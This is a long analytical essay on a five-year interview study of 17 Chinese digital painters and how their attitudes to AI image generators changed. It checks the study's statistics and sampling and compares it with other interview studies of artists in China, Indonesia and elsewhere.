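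This sequence combines remarks from different people. Only one painter, P14, described a whole sequence of their own. In 2025, P14 recalled being excited, then overwhelmed, then wanting to rethink what role AI should play. That account includes no anger or resistance, although P14 had worried in 2022 that a signature might no longer guarantee originality. P14 may have forgotten how worried they were, since people tidy up their past when they retell it, as Rogers's farmers probably did. Or the worry may never have been strong enough to count as resistance. The 2022 interviews are a better guide to how P14 felt then than the 2025 memory, which is the main advantage of interviewing people every year.

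### Did peers and feelings change what painters did?

Meng and colleagues argue that peer influence and emotions reinforced each other, an effect they call "social-emotional resonance". As more people took up AI, the fear of falling behind grew, and shared enthusiasm turned into hype. When communities split, the mood shifted towards fatigue and withdrawal. They say this helps explain why painters' paths varied so much.

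If peers and feelings were a cause of adoption, some painters should have used AI more or less because of what other people did or because of their own feelings. Most of the quotations don't show this.

| Painter | Peer or feeling | What the painter reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| P1, 2022 | AI art all over their feeds | Tried the tools again and thought worse of them |
| P3, 2022 | Fear of being left behind | No change in use |
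| P6, 2023 | Shock and inspiration | Saved AI pictures as colour references |
| P10, 2024 | Colleagues already using AI | Accepted AI, with "no choice" |
| P11, 2023 | Group members posting AI drawings casually | No change in use |
| P9, 2025 | Tiredness with both camps | Muted group chats |
| P14, 2025 | Friends arguing about AI | Four-step workflow, explained by other reasons |

P10 gives the strongest evidence of peer influence, having named colleagues as the reason for using AI, but there are other explanations. P10 also mentioned how fast AI was, which would have been a reason to use it even without peer pressure. P10 was already under that pressure in 2022 but described giving in only two years later, when the tools were much better. Meng and colleagues list P10 as a hobbyist in 2021 and 2022, a professional in 2023 and a game artist at a large company from 2024, so a new employer may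 have mattered more than the colleagues' group chat. That job record may be wrong, because it would be odd for a hobbyist to have colleagues sending AI drafts in 2022, and *Where Does the Human End?* counts P10 among those who began the study as professionals. If it is wrong, the case for peer pressure is somewhat stronger, because the job change is no longer a rival explanation.

P6 in 2023 is the best case for an effect of feelings, because P6 both felt inspired and saved pictures. But P6 saved them for their appealing colour schemes, so better pictures could explain both the inspiration and the saving.

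Researchers who study social networks have run into the same problem with much larger samples. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two reasons why connected people may change together without influencing each other. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. The other is a shared environment, which affects friends at the same time. For example, two game artists in one group chat probably had similar attitudes to new software before they met. They also got access to the same improved generators in the same month, and they may have had the same employer and deadlines. Both could therefore start using AI that spring without either persuading the other.

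Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that it takes strong assumptions to tell whether connected people influenced each other or were already similar, even with data on who knows whom. Meng and colleagues had only the painters' descriptions of their peers. Shalizi and Thomas also found that simple imitation can make a lasting trait look like the cause of a choice. Suppose professionals talk mostly to professionals and hobbyists to hobbyists. If a few professionals happened to start using AI early and others copied them, professionals would end up using it more, even if being a professional gave them no reason to. Imitation could therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups of painters, but probably not all of it, because the professionals also named concrete reasons, such as deadlines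 and clients.

Interviews, unlike network data, let researchers ask people for their reasons, but the answers depend partly on the questions. The interviewers' list included direct questions about whether the painters felt excited about AI, anxious about it or under pressure to learn new technologies, so it is unsurprising that every year's transcripts contain feelings. No question on the list explicitly mentioned colleagues or friends, so when P10 and P3 brought them up, in answer to a broader question or a follow-up, that is some evidence that peers mattered to them. For the same reason, painters who did not mention peers may not have thought to. The list also included a question about what the painters would say to artists who reject AI and to those who rely on it completely, which may have encouraged them to describe their community as two camps.

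If peers and feelings reinforce each other, each must affect the other. The interviews show peers affecting feelings, as when P10 felt out of touch. They contain much less evidence of feelings affecting peers, such as a case where a painter's excitement won over a doubtful colleague. The clearest example is P9, who grew weary of the chats and muted them. But muting the chats cut P9 off from peers' enthusiasm as well as their anger, so the weariness weakened the mutual reinforcement. Polarised groups could lose many moderate members in this way, leaving the arguments to the people who care most.

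*Where Does the Human End?* makes a smaller claim. It still argues that peer norms and emotions shaped what painters were willing to hand over to AI, but it calls this a "descriptive account" and drops the idea of resonance. It also suggests having artists keep diaries as they work. Diaries would help establish the order of events, which an annual interview mostly loses. If a diary showed that a painter first opened an image generator the evening after a colleague posted a good AI background, that would be much better evidence of influence than two remarks made a year apart.

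### Worse pay, but little fear

The 2025 interviews seem to show more concern about AI than the 2025 survey does. Five painters talked about worse pay or work, and six about images that were too perfect or too alike. But in the survey, professionals rated AI's threat to the industry at about 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and hobbyists rated it at nearly 4. Worry about AI's effect on creativity was also low and had not risen significantly since 2024.

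Conflicts like this are common when researchers combine interviews with scores. Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006), in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, described a trial in which 126 people over 60 in Newcastle, England, received advice on claiming welfare benefits. Standard questionnaires showed almost no effect on their health or social lives. But in interviews with 25 of them, those who had gained money described better food, fewer debts and peace of mind. To examine such a conflict, the team suggested checking, among other things, how rigorous each method was, whether the two sets of data were comparable and whether they measured the same outcome. In Newcastle the outcomes did not quite match. Nobody interviewed expected money to cure their illnesses, so a health questionnaire could easily miss how the money had helped them.

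The averages may hide individual painters' complaints. The professional average of 2.5 covers only the five who worked as professionals throughout (P1, P2, P6, P11 and P15). If P2 had rated the threat 8, the other four would have averaged just over 1, and the group average would still be low. P8 is in neither average because P8 went from professional to non-professional during the study. P7 made the same change, and P9 left professional work for a time and came back. Leaving out people who stopped working as professionals probably makes the average understate how threatened the profession felt.

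The survey and the interviews also covered different topics. A painter can lose income and still believe that the industry will survive, perhaps by employing fewer people. One interview question was whether AI mainly threatened lower-tier commercial art, and a painter who thought so might rate the threat to the industry quite low. Painters who complain that generated pictures all look alike may even fear AI less if their own style is recognisable.

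The meaning of the scores may have changed, too. In 2022 the painters were rating a threat they could only imagine, but by 2025 they had lived with it for three years and some of the harm had already happened. P8 said of the lost salary, "That's just normal" (Meng and colleagues' version). Someone who sees a pay cut as normal may no longer rate its cause as a threat, even though they are worse off than when they feared it.

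The interviews are better evidence about pay, because "three or four a day for the same money" is a specific report, while the 2.5 for industry threat is an average of impressions. The interviews and scores can both be right about the pictures, since a person can find individual AI images attractive and still tire of seeing hundreds of them. The simplest check would be to compare each painter's 2025 scores with their interview. If P2 gave the threat a 2 while describing 15 times the work for the same money, the question did not measure what P2 was worried about.

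## What a sample of 17 painters from one country can show

All 17 painters took part in 2021, but some missed later rounds, and the reported numbers differ. In a revised text of the study, Meng and colleagues count 15, 14, 13 and 13 participants for 2022 to 2025. Their appendix table, which lists each painter's field and clients by year, has entries for 15, 15, 14 and 14. The absences they reported in the first version would leave 16, 15, 14 and 14.

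The one-person difference matters because the arithmetic that resolves it also shows how many of the painters changed their minds about AI.

### Checking the averages

The painters seem to have answered the survey in whole numbers from 0 to 10. If so, the answers to each question add up to a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by the number of people who answered. Brown and Heathers turned this into a check called the GRIM test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the steps, which are to find the range of values that round to the printed mean, multiply that range by the number of people who answered, and look for a whole number in the result.

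In 2023 the painters gave the aesthetic value of AI pictures a mean score of 2.73. If each score was a whole number, 15 painters could produce that mean with a total of 41, but 14 could not, because a total of 38 gives 2.71 and a total of 39 gives 2.79. In 2024 the mean score for overall attitude to AI was 8.07. Fourteen painters could produce that mean with a total of 113, but 13 could not, because a total of 104 gives 8.00 and a total of 105 gives 8.08.

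| Year | Count in the revised text | Count in the appendix table | A printed mean | Totals that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 15 | 1.20 | 18 from 15 painters |
| 2023 | 14 | 15 | 2.73 | 41 from 15 painters, none from 14 |
| 2024 | 13 | 14 | 8.07 | 113 from 14 painters, none from 13 |
| 2025 | 13 | 14 | 7.57 | 106 from 14 painters, none from 13 |

The appendix table is almost certainly right. All nine means that the first version reports for 2022 fit 15 painters, which is unlikely to be luck because only 15 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can come from averaging 15 whole-number answers. The first version's means for 2024 and 2025 all fit 14 painters, and none fits 13.

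The GRIM test gives false alarms if people could answer in fractions, or if each person's score is an average of several answers. Even a genuine failure shows only that the numbers are inconsistent, not that anyone made them up. Here a clerical error is much more likely. The first version's table of participants marks four of the 17 painters "attrition", which would leave 13. But two of the four, P7 and P8, had only stopped working professionally and still gave interviews, while P3, who was absent from 2024, is not marked.

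A bigger problem is that the significance tests in the first version assume that 17 painters answered in both of the years being compared. Meng and colleagues used paired t-tests, which compare each person's scores in two different years. They report the results as t(16), where the number in brackets is one less than the number of pairs. According to the appendix, only 15 painters answered in both 2021 and 2022, 14 in both 2022 and 2023, 13 in both 2023 and 2024, and 14 in both 2024 and 2025. The effect sizes also assume 17 pairs.

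Either the researchers filled in the missing answers or they ran the tests with the wrong number of people. Their description of the analysis mentions "addressing missing values" but does not explain how. Filling in answers makes a result look more certain than it is, because it increases the sample size without adding information. The revised text drops the tests and calls the numbers descriptive, meaning they apply only to these painters.

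### At least 13 of 14 warmed to AI

The mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) limit what individual painters can have answered. In 2022 the mean for overall attitude was 1.20 and the standard deviation 1.37. Fifteen whole-number scores can only produce these figures if they add up to 18 and their squares add up to 48. Two scores of 5 would bring the sum of squares to 50, so at most one painter can have scored 5 or more.

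The 14 scores in 2024 had a mean of 8.07 and a standard deviation of 1.21, so they add up to 113 and their squares add up to 931. With those totals, no score can be below 5. All 14 painters had also answered in 2022, when at most one of them gave AI a score of 5 or higher. At least 13 therefore gave AI a higher score in 2024 than in 2022.

The group's average rose a long way, and few of the painters stayed where they were. The result doesn't show why they changed, or that the low scores of 2022 were a stage of resistance, since the painters had different reasons for thinking little of AI.

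The fall in 2022 was much smaller than the rise that followed. The average score for overall attitude fell from 2.18 to 1.20, but P16 and P17 answered in 2021 and not in 2022. Depending on what those two scored, the average of the other 15 fell by between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The painters already had a low opinion of AI in 2021, and it was slightly lower a year later. The interviews, in which the tone changed from amused to hostile, are better evidence of the turn to resistance than the scores.

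This is partly because many answers were already at or near the ends of the scale. In 2022 the mean for aesthetic value was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.62, so eleven of the 15 painters must have answered 0, three 1 and one 2. A painter who found the pictures dull and one who found them insulting would both have chosen 0. At the other end of the scale, the mean for attention to copyright and authorship was 9.57 in 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so eight painters must have answered 10 and six 9. The mean and standard deviation were the same in 2025. Meng and colleagues describe this concern as stable, but the painters could hardly have given higher answers if it had grown.

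### Who is missing from the average

Survivorship bias arises when researchers measure only the people who stayed in a group. Suppose 40 of 100 illustrators use AI and 60 refuse. Over two years, 30 of the refusers leave the profession, perhaps because their clients stopped calling, while the other 70 illustrators stay and work as before. A survey of working illustrators would then find 40 users among 70, so the share of users would have risen from 40% to 57% without anyone changing their mind. A researcher who drew a new sample each year would report that illustrators were moving from refusing AI to using it.

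Interviewing the same people repeatedly protects against this, as long as the researchers keep interviewing those who leave the profession. Meng and colleagues kept interviewing P7 and P8 after both lost their professional status. But their comparison of professionals with hobbyists uses only five of the eleven painters who started as professionals. It leaves out P7, P8 and P9, as well as P3, P5 and P16, who each missed at least one round. The line for "professionals" on the study's charts therefore shows only painters who stayed professional.

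A rough calculation suggests that leaving out the painters who lost professional work did not make professionals look too fond of AI, although one would expect it to. In 2025 the overall attitude scores of all 14 painters add up to 106. The five professionals averaged close to 8, or about 40 points in total, and the four hobbyists averaged around 6, or another 24. That leaves about 42 points for the five painters in neither group (P5, P7, P8, P9 and P10), or roughly 8.4 each. Even if P5, P9 and P10 all gave AI a 10, P7 and P8 would have had to average about 6. The painters who lost professional work apparently did not turn against AI as a tool, at least not strongly, which fits P8 shrugging off the lost salary. The same calculation isn't possible for the question about threats to the industry, where leaving them out may matter more.

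Painters leaving the study can't explain the main pattern in the scores, a rise to 2024 followed by a levelling-off. The rise took place among people who had also answered in 2022, and the same 14 painters answered in 2024 and 2025.

Selection may have mattered more before the study began. Meng and colleagues recruited through posts on Chinese social media and accepted only people who had heard of generative AI and would commit to five years of questions about it. Painters who hated the subject or were thinking of giving up drawing had little reason to apply. The 17 participants were between 19 and 34 years old, and all but one had a university education. The sample therefore included no older illustrators with decades of habits and established clients, who might have much more to lose by changing methods, or much less need to change.

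The comparison between professionals and hobbyists also involves only nine people, five professionals and four hobbyists. Even if the two groups didn't differ, every professional would outscore every hobbyist on a given question about once in 126 times by chance, and with 12 questions, such a result is more likely to turn up somewhere in the survey. Any overlap between the groups' scores makes chance a likelier explanation. Meng and colleagues concede that the quicker adoption they saw among professionals may not hold in a larger or more varied group.

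### Everyone lived through the same five years

Nearly all the painters warmed to AI between 2022 and 2024, and there are at least three possible explanations. The generators improved enormously, clients and employers came to expect AI, and the painters themselves changed, as people in their twenties do. P4 was 19 at the start and about 23 at the end, P10 went from hobbyist to professional, and P2 left a company to work for private clients. These changes happened over the same few years, so it is very hard to tell how much each one contributed.

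When a study follows one group, everyone in it gains a year of age and experience with each calendar year. Data from that group alone therefore can't show whether the painters came to like AI better because they were older and more experienced, or whether anyone would have liked it better in 2024 than in 2022. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed new 19-year-olds every year, to be compared with P4 at the same age.

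The hobbyists are a partial check on the role of the market. They had no employers or clients to please, yet they went from near the bottom of the scale in 2022 to around 6 in 2025, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain most of the rise. The professionals ended about two points higher, perhaps because of the market. But they had been more positive than the hobbyists since 2021, before there was much of a market for AI pictures, so the market may not explain even that gap.

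With planning, the researchers could quite easily have tested whether the pictures had improved or the painters' tastes had changed. They could have saved 50 AI pictures from 2022 and asked the painters to rate them again each year, mixed in with new ones. If the old pictures still scored near zero in 2025 while the new ones scored 7, the painters had kept their standards and the pictures had improved enough to meet them. If the old pictures had climbed to 5 or 6, the painters had got used to the look. The second result would be much better support for an explanation based on peers and feelings, because the pictures would have stayed the same.

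A similar comparison would help show the influence of clients. In any given year, some publishers forbid AI while others assume that everyone uses it. Illustrators who work for the two kinds of publisher have the same tools and see the same news, so neither would easily explain a difference between the two groups. The difference could still reflect who chooses to work for whom, a problem similar to homophily in the discussion of group chats.

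### Chinese studios and Chinese courts

In surveys of the general public, attitudes to AI vary widely by country. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of people in China and 65% in India expect more use of AI to improve the economy, while in Australia and New Zealand more people expect it to harm their economy than help it. In Australia, 36% are excited about AI and 67% are nervous (many people are both). Levels of both feelings are low in Japan, so there is no single Asian pattern. On average, though, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found people in Asia and Latin America more inclined to see benefits, and people in Europe and North America more inclined to be nervous.

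Countries differ less in the direction their opinion of AI is moving than in how favorable it is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, the share of people who think the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 9 percentage points in China, 12 in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. The painters warmed to AI in years when the public was doing the same in some very different countries. This is a mild reason to doubt that the change was peculiar to China, but it tells us little about artists themselves, because someone who likes AI for translating a menu may still object to it on a book cover.

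The way Chinese painters earn a living may matter more. Meng and colleagues say that the industrialisation of illustration, changing copyright norms and shifts in national policy may have shaped both the painters' anxieties and their turn to pragmatism.

The appendix table gives some support to the first of these. Of the eleven painters who were professionals in 2021, six worked for large companies, three for small companies, one for a publisher and one (P3) for private clients. In a game studio, the employer decides how many drawings a week are enough, and colleagues can see who is falling behind. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey respondents mostly live in North America and mostly never use AI, also found that the pressure to use it was concentrated in formal employment. The contrast between the two studies could therefore have as much to do with having an employer as with living in China.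 A sample of ten company artists and one independent artist is not enough to separate these explanations.

Government policy may be another explanation. *Digital and AI transformation in the contemporary art industry in China* draws on interviews from 2023 and 2024, including 30 with visual artists. It describes a large national effort to build digital technology and AI into the art sector's policies, regulations and organisations, and attributes artists' widespread adoption to that effort. The study covers contemporary art, where museums and state bodies matter more than they do at a mobile game company. But if official encouragement also reached the game studios, the painters felt a push toward adoption that illustrators elsewhere may not feel.

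The law also changed while the study was running. In 2022 P7 complained that there were no proper laws about AI. In August 2023 China's first rules for public generative AI services took effect, requiring developers to respect intellectual property when they train models. That November the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with Stable Diffusion could be copyrighted, and that the copyright belonged to the person who had written the prompts and adjusted the settings. Two months earlier, the United States Copyright Office had refused to register the Midjourney picture that won Jason Allen his prize in Colorado. Artists who worry about what a signature is worth, or whether a client will really own the work, are partly worrying about what a court would decide. By the end of 2023, a painter in Shanghai and one in Chicago had different reasons to worry, even if they used the same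 program in the same way.

### Memory, translation and a yearly appointment

Once a year, the painters discussed the previous twelve months in an interview lasting 45 to 60 minutes. A year is much easier to remember than five, but painters can still forget their reasons in that time. Someone who first opened an image generator in spring because a client insisted, and found it useful by autumn, may well tell an interviewer in winter that they use it because it's useful, without mentioning the client. Meng and colleagues list recall among the study's weaknesses, along with the possibility that the painters came to mean different things by the same answers.

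The researchers recorded the interviews online and transcribed them into English within 48 hours, and at least two of them checked each transcript. Despite this care, the data reflect translators' choices. The everyday Chinese word for rubbish, *laji*, can become "trash", "garbage" or "worthless" in English, and a mild grumble can come out sounding venomous. The count of negative descriptions, which fell steeply between 2022 and 2023, depends on such choices. If different people translated the two rounds of interviews, part of the drop could come from the translation. Some quotations also differ between the two papers on these painters, and an innocent explanation would be that the same Chinese sentence was translated twice.

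Being studied can also change what painters do and think, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. In 2021 only P1 reported any use of AI for painting. A painter who knows that a researcher will ask again next year which AI tools they have used has a reason to try one and to notice their own opinions about it.

This matters most for the last of the three phases. The interviewers asked whether someone skilled with AI could be called an artist and whether AI pictures have artistic value. After four or five rounds of such questions, a painter might well arrive at a considered view of which parts of a picture to do themselves. A colleague with the same job but no annual interview might never put such a view into words. The researchers could have tested this by interviewing a dozen other painters for the first time in 2025. If those painters described limits like P6's rule about faces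 without much prompting, the reflective phase would be more than a product of the study.

### What a small sample is for

A sample of 17 painters is too small to give reliable percentages. At least four of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 had set limits on their use of AI. Even if those 14 had been drawn at random from all digital painters in China, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. They were also volunteers, so they may not be representative.

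A small sample is much better for finding out what kinds of reaction exist than for measuring how common each one is. If one painter in ten has a particular reaction to AI, a random group of 17 has an 83% chance of including at least one such painter. If only one in fifty does, the chance drops to 29%. So 17 people are enough to find most of the common reactions, but far too few to rank them or to be sure of finding the rare ones.

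Interviewers often stop at saturation, the point at which new interviews no longer bring up new themes. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2021) reviewed 23 articles that had tested when this happens. In those that used real interviews, saturation usually took 9 to 17 interviews, mostly in studies of fairly similar people with a narrow question. Research across several countries needed more. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, an analysis of 25 interviews, found that nine were enough to identify the range of issues people raised, but understanding those issues properly took 16 to 24.

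By these standards, the 15 interviews in 2022 probably captured most of the objections that painters like these had to AI, but were slightly too few to understand those objections. The comparison between five professionals and four hobbyists is weaker, since each group is well below nine. The painters also varied, from a design student to a graphic designer who worked for a publisher to artists at large game companies, and a varied group needs more interviews than a uniform one.

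Malterud and colleagues argue in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) that a study needs fewer participants when each one provides more relevant information, which they call information power. A narrow aim, participants who closely match the question, the use of established theory, rich conversations and an analysis focused on a single case all allow for a smaller sample.

The painters' study does well on some of these and badly on others. Its great strength is its interviews, which the appendix puts at 75, totalling at least 56 hours, with people the researchers had got to know over several years. But the aim was broad, covering attitudes, working methods, identity, copyright, peers and emotions. The researchers offer "identity and value negotiation" as a contribution of their own, not as an established theory that guided the study. And although they kept a file on each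 painter, their main claims are about patterns across painters, which take more people to establish than an account of one person does.

*Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* used the same reasoning to justify 35 participants from a single hospital, and it had a ready-made framework to guide the analysis. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (2018) reports that interview studies across a range of fields often explain their sample sizes poorly or not at all.

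### What the fifth interview adds to the first

If Meng and colleagues had interviewed the 14 painters only once, in 2025, they would have found people who gave AI about 7.6 out of 10, and they would have had to rely on the painters' memories for everything earlier. They could not have known that 11 of the 15 painters in 2022 had scored the beauty of AI pictures at zero, and some of those painters might not have admitted it, even to themselves.

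Repeated interviews also show changes that are later reversed. P9 was an animator at a large company in 2022, had no professional status in 2023 and was illustrating for a small company in 2024. Interviews in only 2022 and 2024 would have shown the move from animation to illustration but missed the year without professional work. A 2025 survey limited to working professionals would exclude P7 and P8, although they know something about AI and employment that the other painters don't.

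Following people closely is also a good way to test claims about everybody. A handful of well-documented exceptions would disprove the theory that every artist has to reject AI before adopting it, however small the sample. P14, who settled into a way of working with AI and never seems to have rejected it outright, comes close to being such an exception. But however long researchers spend with 17 painters, they can't establish how often something happens, such as whether most painters end up like P6.

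### Where the findings might apply

Qualitative researchers have long argued about whether findings from studies like this one apply to anyone beyond the participants. Lincoln and Guba wrote in 1985 that "the only generalization is: there is no generalization". *Designed Generalization from Qualitative Research* describes that line as still much quoted and argues that there are now many alternatives. One is transferability, which Drisko distinguishes from universal generalization. Transferring a finding means applying what researchers learned about particular people, places and periods to others that nobody has studied directly. This is safer when the two settings are more alike, so people who know the second setting well are often best placed to judge.

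A concept artist at a game company in Seoul is a fairly good match for the Chinese painters. Her employer counts drawings, her colleagues post their drafts where everyone can see them, and she has the same generators. P2's experience of working faster for the same pay is relevant to negotiating her contract. A Canadian who illustrates picture books for two publishers that forbid AI, and who sells prints at conventions that ban it, is a poor match. She has no professional incentive to use AI and would be penalized for it. She may recognize the painters' objections from 2022, but the study gives little reason to expect her to change as they later did.

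For the study's findings to apply to other artists, the period has to match as well as the place. Someone who joined P6's studio straight from college in late 2026 would share P6's country and employer. But they would never have worked there before image generators arrived, and the first AI pictures they judged as a professional would already have been good. On how artists come to accept AI, this newcomer may have less in common with P6 than the artist in Seoul does.

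## Interview studies of other artists, in China and elsewhere

Other researchers have interviewed gallery artists and art students in China, illustrators in Indonesia, designers in Europe, and people who were making art with neural networks years before Midjourney. Few of these artists describe moving from resistance to adoption to rethinking, as the digital painters did. Some don't mention resisting, others still refuse to use AI, and a few began as enthusiasts and now want to get away from it. Most of the researchers spoke to each artist only once, and several spoke only to artists who already used AI, so these interviews are weaker evidence of change than the yearly interviews with the digital painters.

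### Gallery artists who don't describe resisting

The artists in *Digital and AI transformation in the contemporary art industry in China* differ most from the digital painters. The researchers interviewed 30 visual artists and 23 arts professionals, such as curators and gallery owners, between May 2023 and February 2024, and surveyed 110 artists in spring 2024. Most of the interviewed artists made sculpture, installations, video or multimedia work. Three were painters, and the list of participants includes no illustrators.

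These artists spoke warmly about AI. An animator who works under the name CHILLCHILL felt freer because images, video and music could now all go into one performance. Wang Xin, who makes interactive installations, liked Stable Diffusion because artists can control it and train it themselves.

The researchers' model of the change has four steps. In the first, integration, the state writes AI into its plans for the art sector and encourages people and institutions to use it. In the second, adoption, artists try the tools and get used to them. The researchers think the pandemic helped by giving artists time to experiment. In the third, acceptance, artists see that the tools save time, and no longer mind if AI supplies ideas as well as doing chores. In the last, adaptation, the artist's job changes, and much of it becomes writing prompts and working with the results.

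None of the four steps is resistance, and the model doesn't account for artists who try AI and then drop it. The first step describes a country rather than a person, so the four steps can't be stages that each artist passes through. In this model, artists adopt AI before they accept it, as some of the digital painters did.

The evidence for this sequence is thin. The interviews covered how and when artists had adopted and accepted digital technologies, which takes for granted that they had. An artist who was furious about AI in 2022 could answer such questions fully without mentioning that anger.

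"AI" also meant much more than image generators. In the survey, 19 artists said they started using AI in 2020, 9 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 21 in 2023. The 28 who started in 2020 or 2021 began before Midjourney or Stable Diffusion was open to the public. The most popular program was ChatGPT, and several of the people interviewed used AI to debug code or write video scripts, which an artist can welcome while still disliking generated pictures.

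The researchers found their first interviewees through galleries and museums in Shanghai, then asked them to suggest others. They advertised the survey in online art groups, including some devoted to digital and new media art, where artists who dislike digital tools probably spend little time. Neither method can show how many of China's gallery artists use AI.

The reported share of interviewees who use AI, 87.5%, is also doubtful, because no whole number of people out of 53 gives that percentage. It is exactly 42 out of 48, and an earlier paper from the same research, *Digital art work and AI* (Duester, 2024), had 48 interviews. The percentage may therefore leave out the people interviewed last. The two papers quote some of the same artists, so they count as one body of evidence.

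Even so, these artists had good reasons not to resist. They sell sculptures, installations and performances under their own names, and a program that debugs code or suggests shapes doesn't produce what they sell. Duester describes a sector of mostly self-employed people with irregular incomes who often combine several jobs, so a free or cheap assistant is welcome. An illustrator at a game company, by contrast, is paid to draw, which is what an image generator does.

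### Students who disliked AI before they used it

Zhang and Li (2024), in *Confrontation or Acceptance*, interviewed 20 first-year students from one university's art college in May and June 2024. Most said they had a low opinion of AI before using it. When they tried it, all 20 were astonished by its speed, but many then became frustrated because they could not get it to draw what they had in mind. Those who kept going learned to use the tools well, and their opinion rose again.

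These students were in their first year of art college in 2024, so they help test whether resistance was limited to 2022. Most still reported starting out hostile, which is some support for treating resistance as a real first stage.

But their hostility came partly from a belief about how the software works, unlike that of a professional who fears losing commissions. Eight of the 20 thought that a generator cuts patches out of existing pictures and pastes them together. They called the results "stitched corpses" and were strongly against AI art. The other 12 thought that it learns patterns and makes new pictures from them, which is closer to the truth. A student who changes their mind after learning how a generator works has corrected a mistake rather than come to terms with a threat.

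All 20 believed that developers had trained AI on artists' work without permission, including the students who had come to like it, so this objection can't explain why some supported AI and others opposed it. Some students became more tolerant without using AI any more than before. They had noticed how many people outside the art world enjoyed it and concluded that artists' resistance would achieve little.

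The digital painters' three phases include nothing like the frustration after first use. This frustration fits Davis's emphasis on ease of use, but it also partly reflects the software of early 2024. One student complained that the program produced a finished picture rather than separate layers, which made the picture hard to alter even in Photoshop. Nano Banana 3 can produce layers, so a student starting today might be frustrated for less time.

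Zhang and Li drew the rise and fall of students' opinions as a curve, but they did not measure it or report how many students went through each part. The final rise describes only students who persisted, so the curve would still end high even if half the class had given up in frustration. The researchers also say that students who disliked AI were less likely to volunteer, so overall opinion was probably more negative than the curve shows.

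Some of the students hid their use of AI. One always edited the picture by hand at the end so nobody could tell. Another sometimes handed in unedited generated work when short of time and hoped nobody would notice. Even in the year of these interviews, when the digital painters gave AI an average of 8 out of 10, artists in China could lose the respect of their peers by using it.

### Artists who used machine learning before it was popular

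*Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution* (Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 artists who had each made at least one work involving machine learning before 2020. The researchers found 124 such artists in six online galleries, wrote to 70, and did nearly all the interviews between September and December 2024. Two of the 30 work as a duo and gave a joint interview, so the counts below are out of 29.

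Many of these artists collected their own training pictures and trained small networks on them instead of typing requests into a finished product, and they enjoyed the networks' mistakes. For *Myriad (Tulips)*, from 2018, Anna Ridler assembled a huge set of tulip photographs by hand and trained a model on it. These artists had already been working with AI for years when Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022.

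Only some of these artists went from enthusiasm to distance, the opposite direction from the digital painters. Two wanted to move away from machine learning altogether, and one of them had "fallen out of love" with a field that seemed to do more harm than good. Six had stopped chasing new tools to spend more time on their ideas. Six were happy to keep using old tools they knew, including one who had used the same graphics card, with three gigabytes of memory, for years. But six were still eagerly trying whatever came out, and three planned to keep working with AI critically, by misusing it to expose its limits. The groups can overlap, and they don't include everyone.

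Much of the distance these artists kept was from mass-market generators rather than from AI itself. Twelve of the 29 used the new large models in their practice in some way, and eight of these valued chatbots for taking over technical chores. Terence Broad altered Stable Diffusion so that it would stop producing human bodies. In the resulting work, *Ghosts*, typing a supermodel's name still brought up a recognisable likeness.

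AI became less attractive to some of these artists as its pictures improved. Eleven had noticed the images change from strange and glitchy to realistic and predictable. Six disliked the change and three welcomed it. One compared the older images to vinyl records and the newer ones to CDs. Seven found written prompts restrictive, and seven complained that they could no longer take a model apart because companies now keep them on their own servers.

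Better pictures could explain the digital painters' change of heart only if the painters wanted polished images they could use in a job. An artist who wants surprises may like the same program less with every release. Perceived usefulness, in Davis's sense, therefore depends on the kind of work an artist does.

Five of the 29 reported a new hostility in the art world. One, who had worked in editorial illustration, said that nobody had objected to the AI tools a few years earlier, but now some people refused to collaborate because of how developers had obtained the training data. A poet who writes with computer programs found that strangers assumed the poems came from ChatGPT. Neither had changed their own practice much.

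They disagreed about whether the disapproval was fair. Four thought that nobody could build a large model ethically, because it needs so much data that its developers couldn't ask everyone's permission. Three thought that only the way an artist uses a model matters. Another three put the freedom to remix other people's work first. One artist held back a finished piece for about six months because of doubts about the large model behind it.

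Sanchez and colleagues warn that they recorded artists' plans but did not check whether the artists carried them out. Their sample may also understate how many artists have given up on AI, because those who did so in 2022 had less reason than the others to answer an email about it.

### Illustrators who refuse

Puruhita and Adrianto (2025), in *The Influence of Modality on Digital Artists' Perceptions*, interviewed nine digital artists in Indonesia in 2024. The artists' jobs resemble those of the Chinese digital painters, but seven of the nine rejected AI. Three objected that developers had used artists' work without consent, two feared for their livelihoods and for the authenticity of art, and two felt disgust. One student said that AI pictures physically repulsed them.

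The other two, students aged 20 and 21, accepted AI, mainly because they thought its advance was inevitable. All five working artists, including a freelance illustrator, a comic artist and a storyboard artist, opposed it. In China, professionals warmed to AI more than hobbyists did, so being a professional doesn't affect attitudes the same way everywhere.

The researchers explain the split using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's ideas. He treated training, connections and money as forms of capital that shape people's tastes and choices. They argue that artists with strong art training reject AI because it breaks the rules they learned, while the two who accepted it had little money and weak ties to other artists, and so could not insist on artistic purity. The explanation is plausible, but nine people are too few to test it. Two of the four students rejected AI, and a difference in money,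 friends or temperament could explain why the other two did not.

Peers clearly influenced at least one of them to reject AI. A student said, "My community is largely anti-AI too. So naturally, I followed suit", which is unusually direct evidence of peer influence. A storyboard artist who knew about AI art only from Instagram and TikTok rejected it without having used it.

The researchers did not explicitly tell the artists that the interviews were for research. This may have made the answers franker, but it also meant that the artists could not properly agree to take part, which is awkward because consent was the most common objection in the study.

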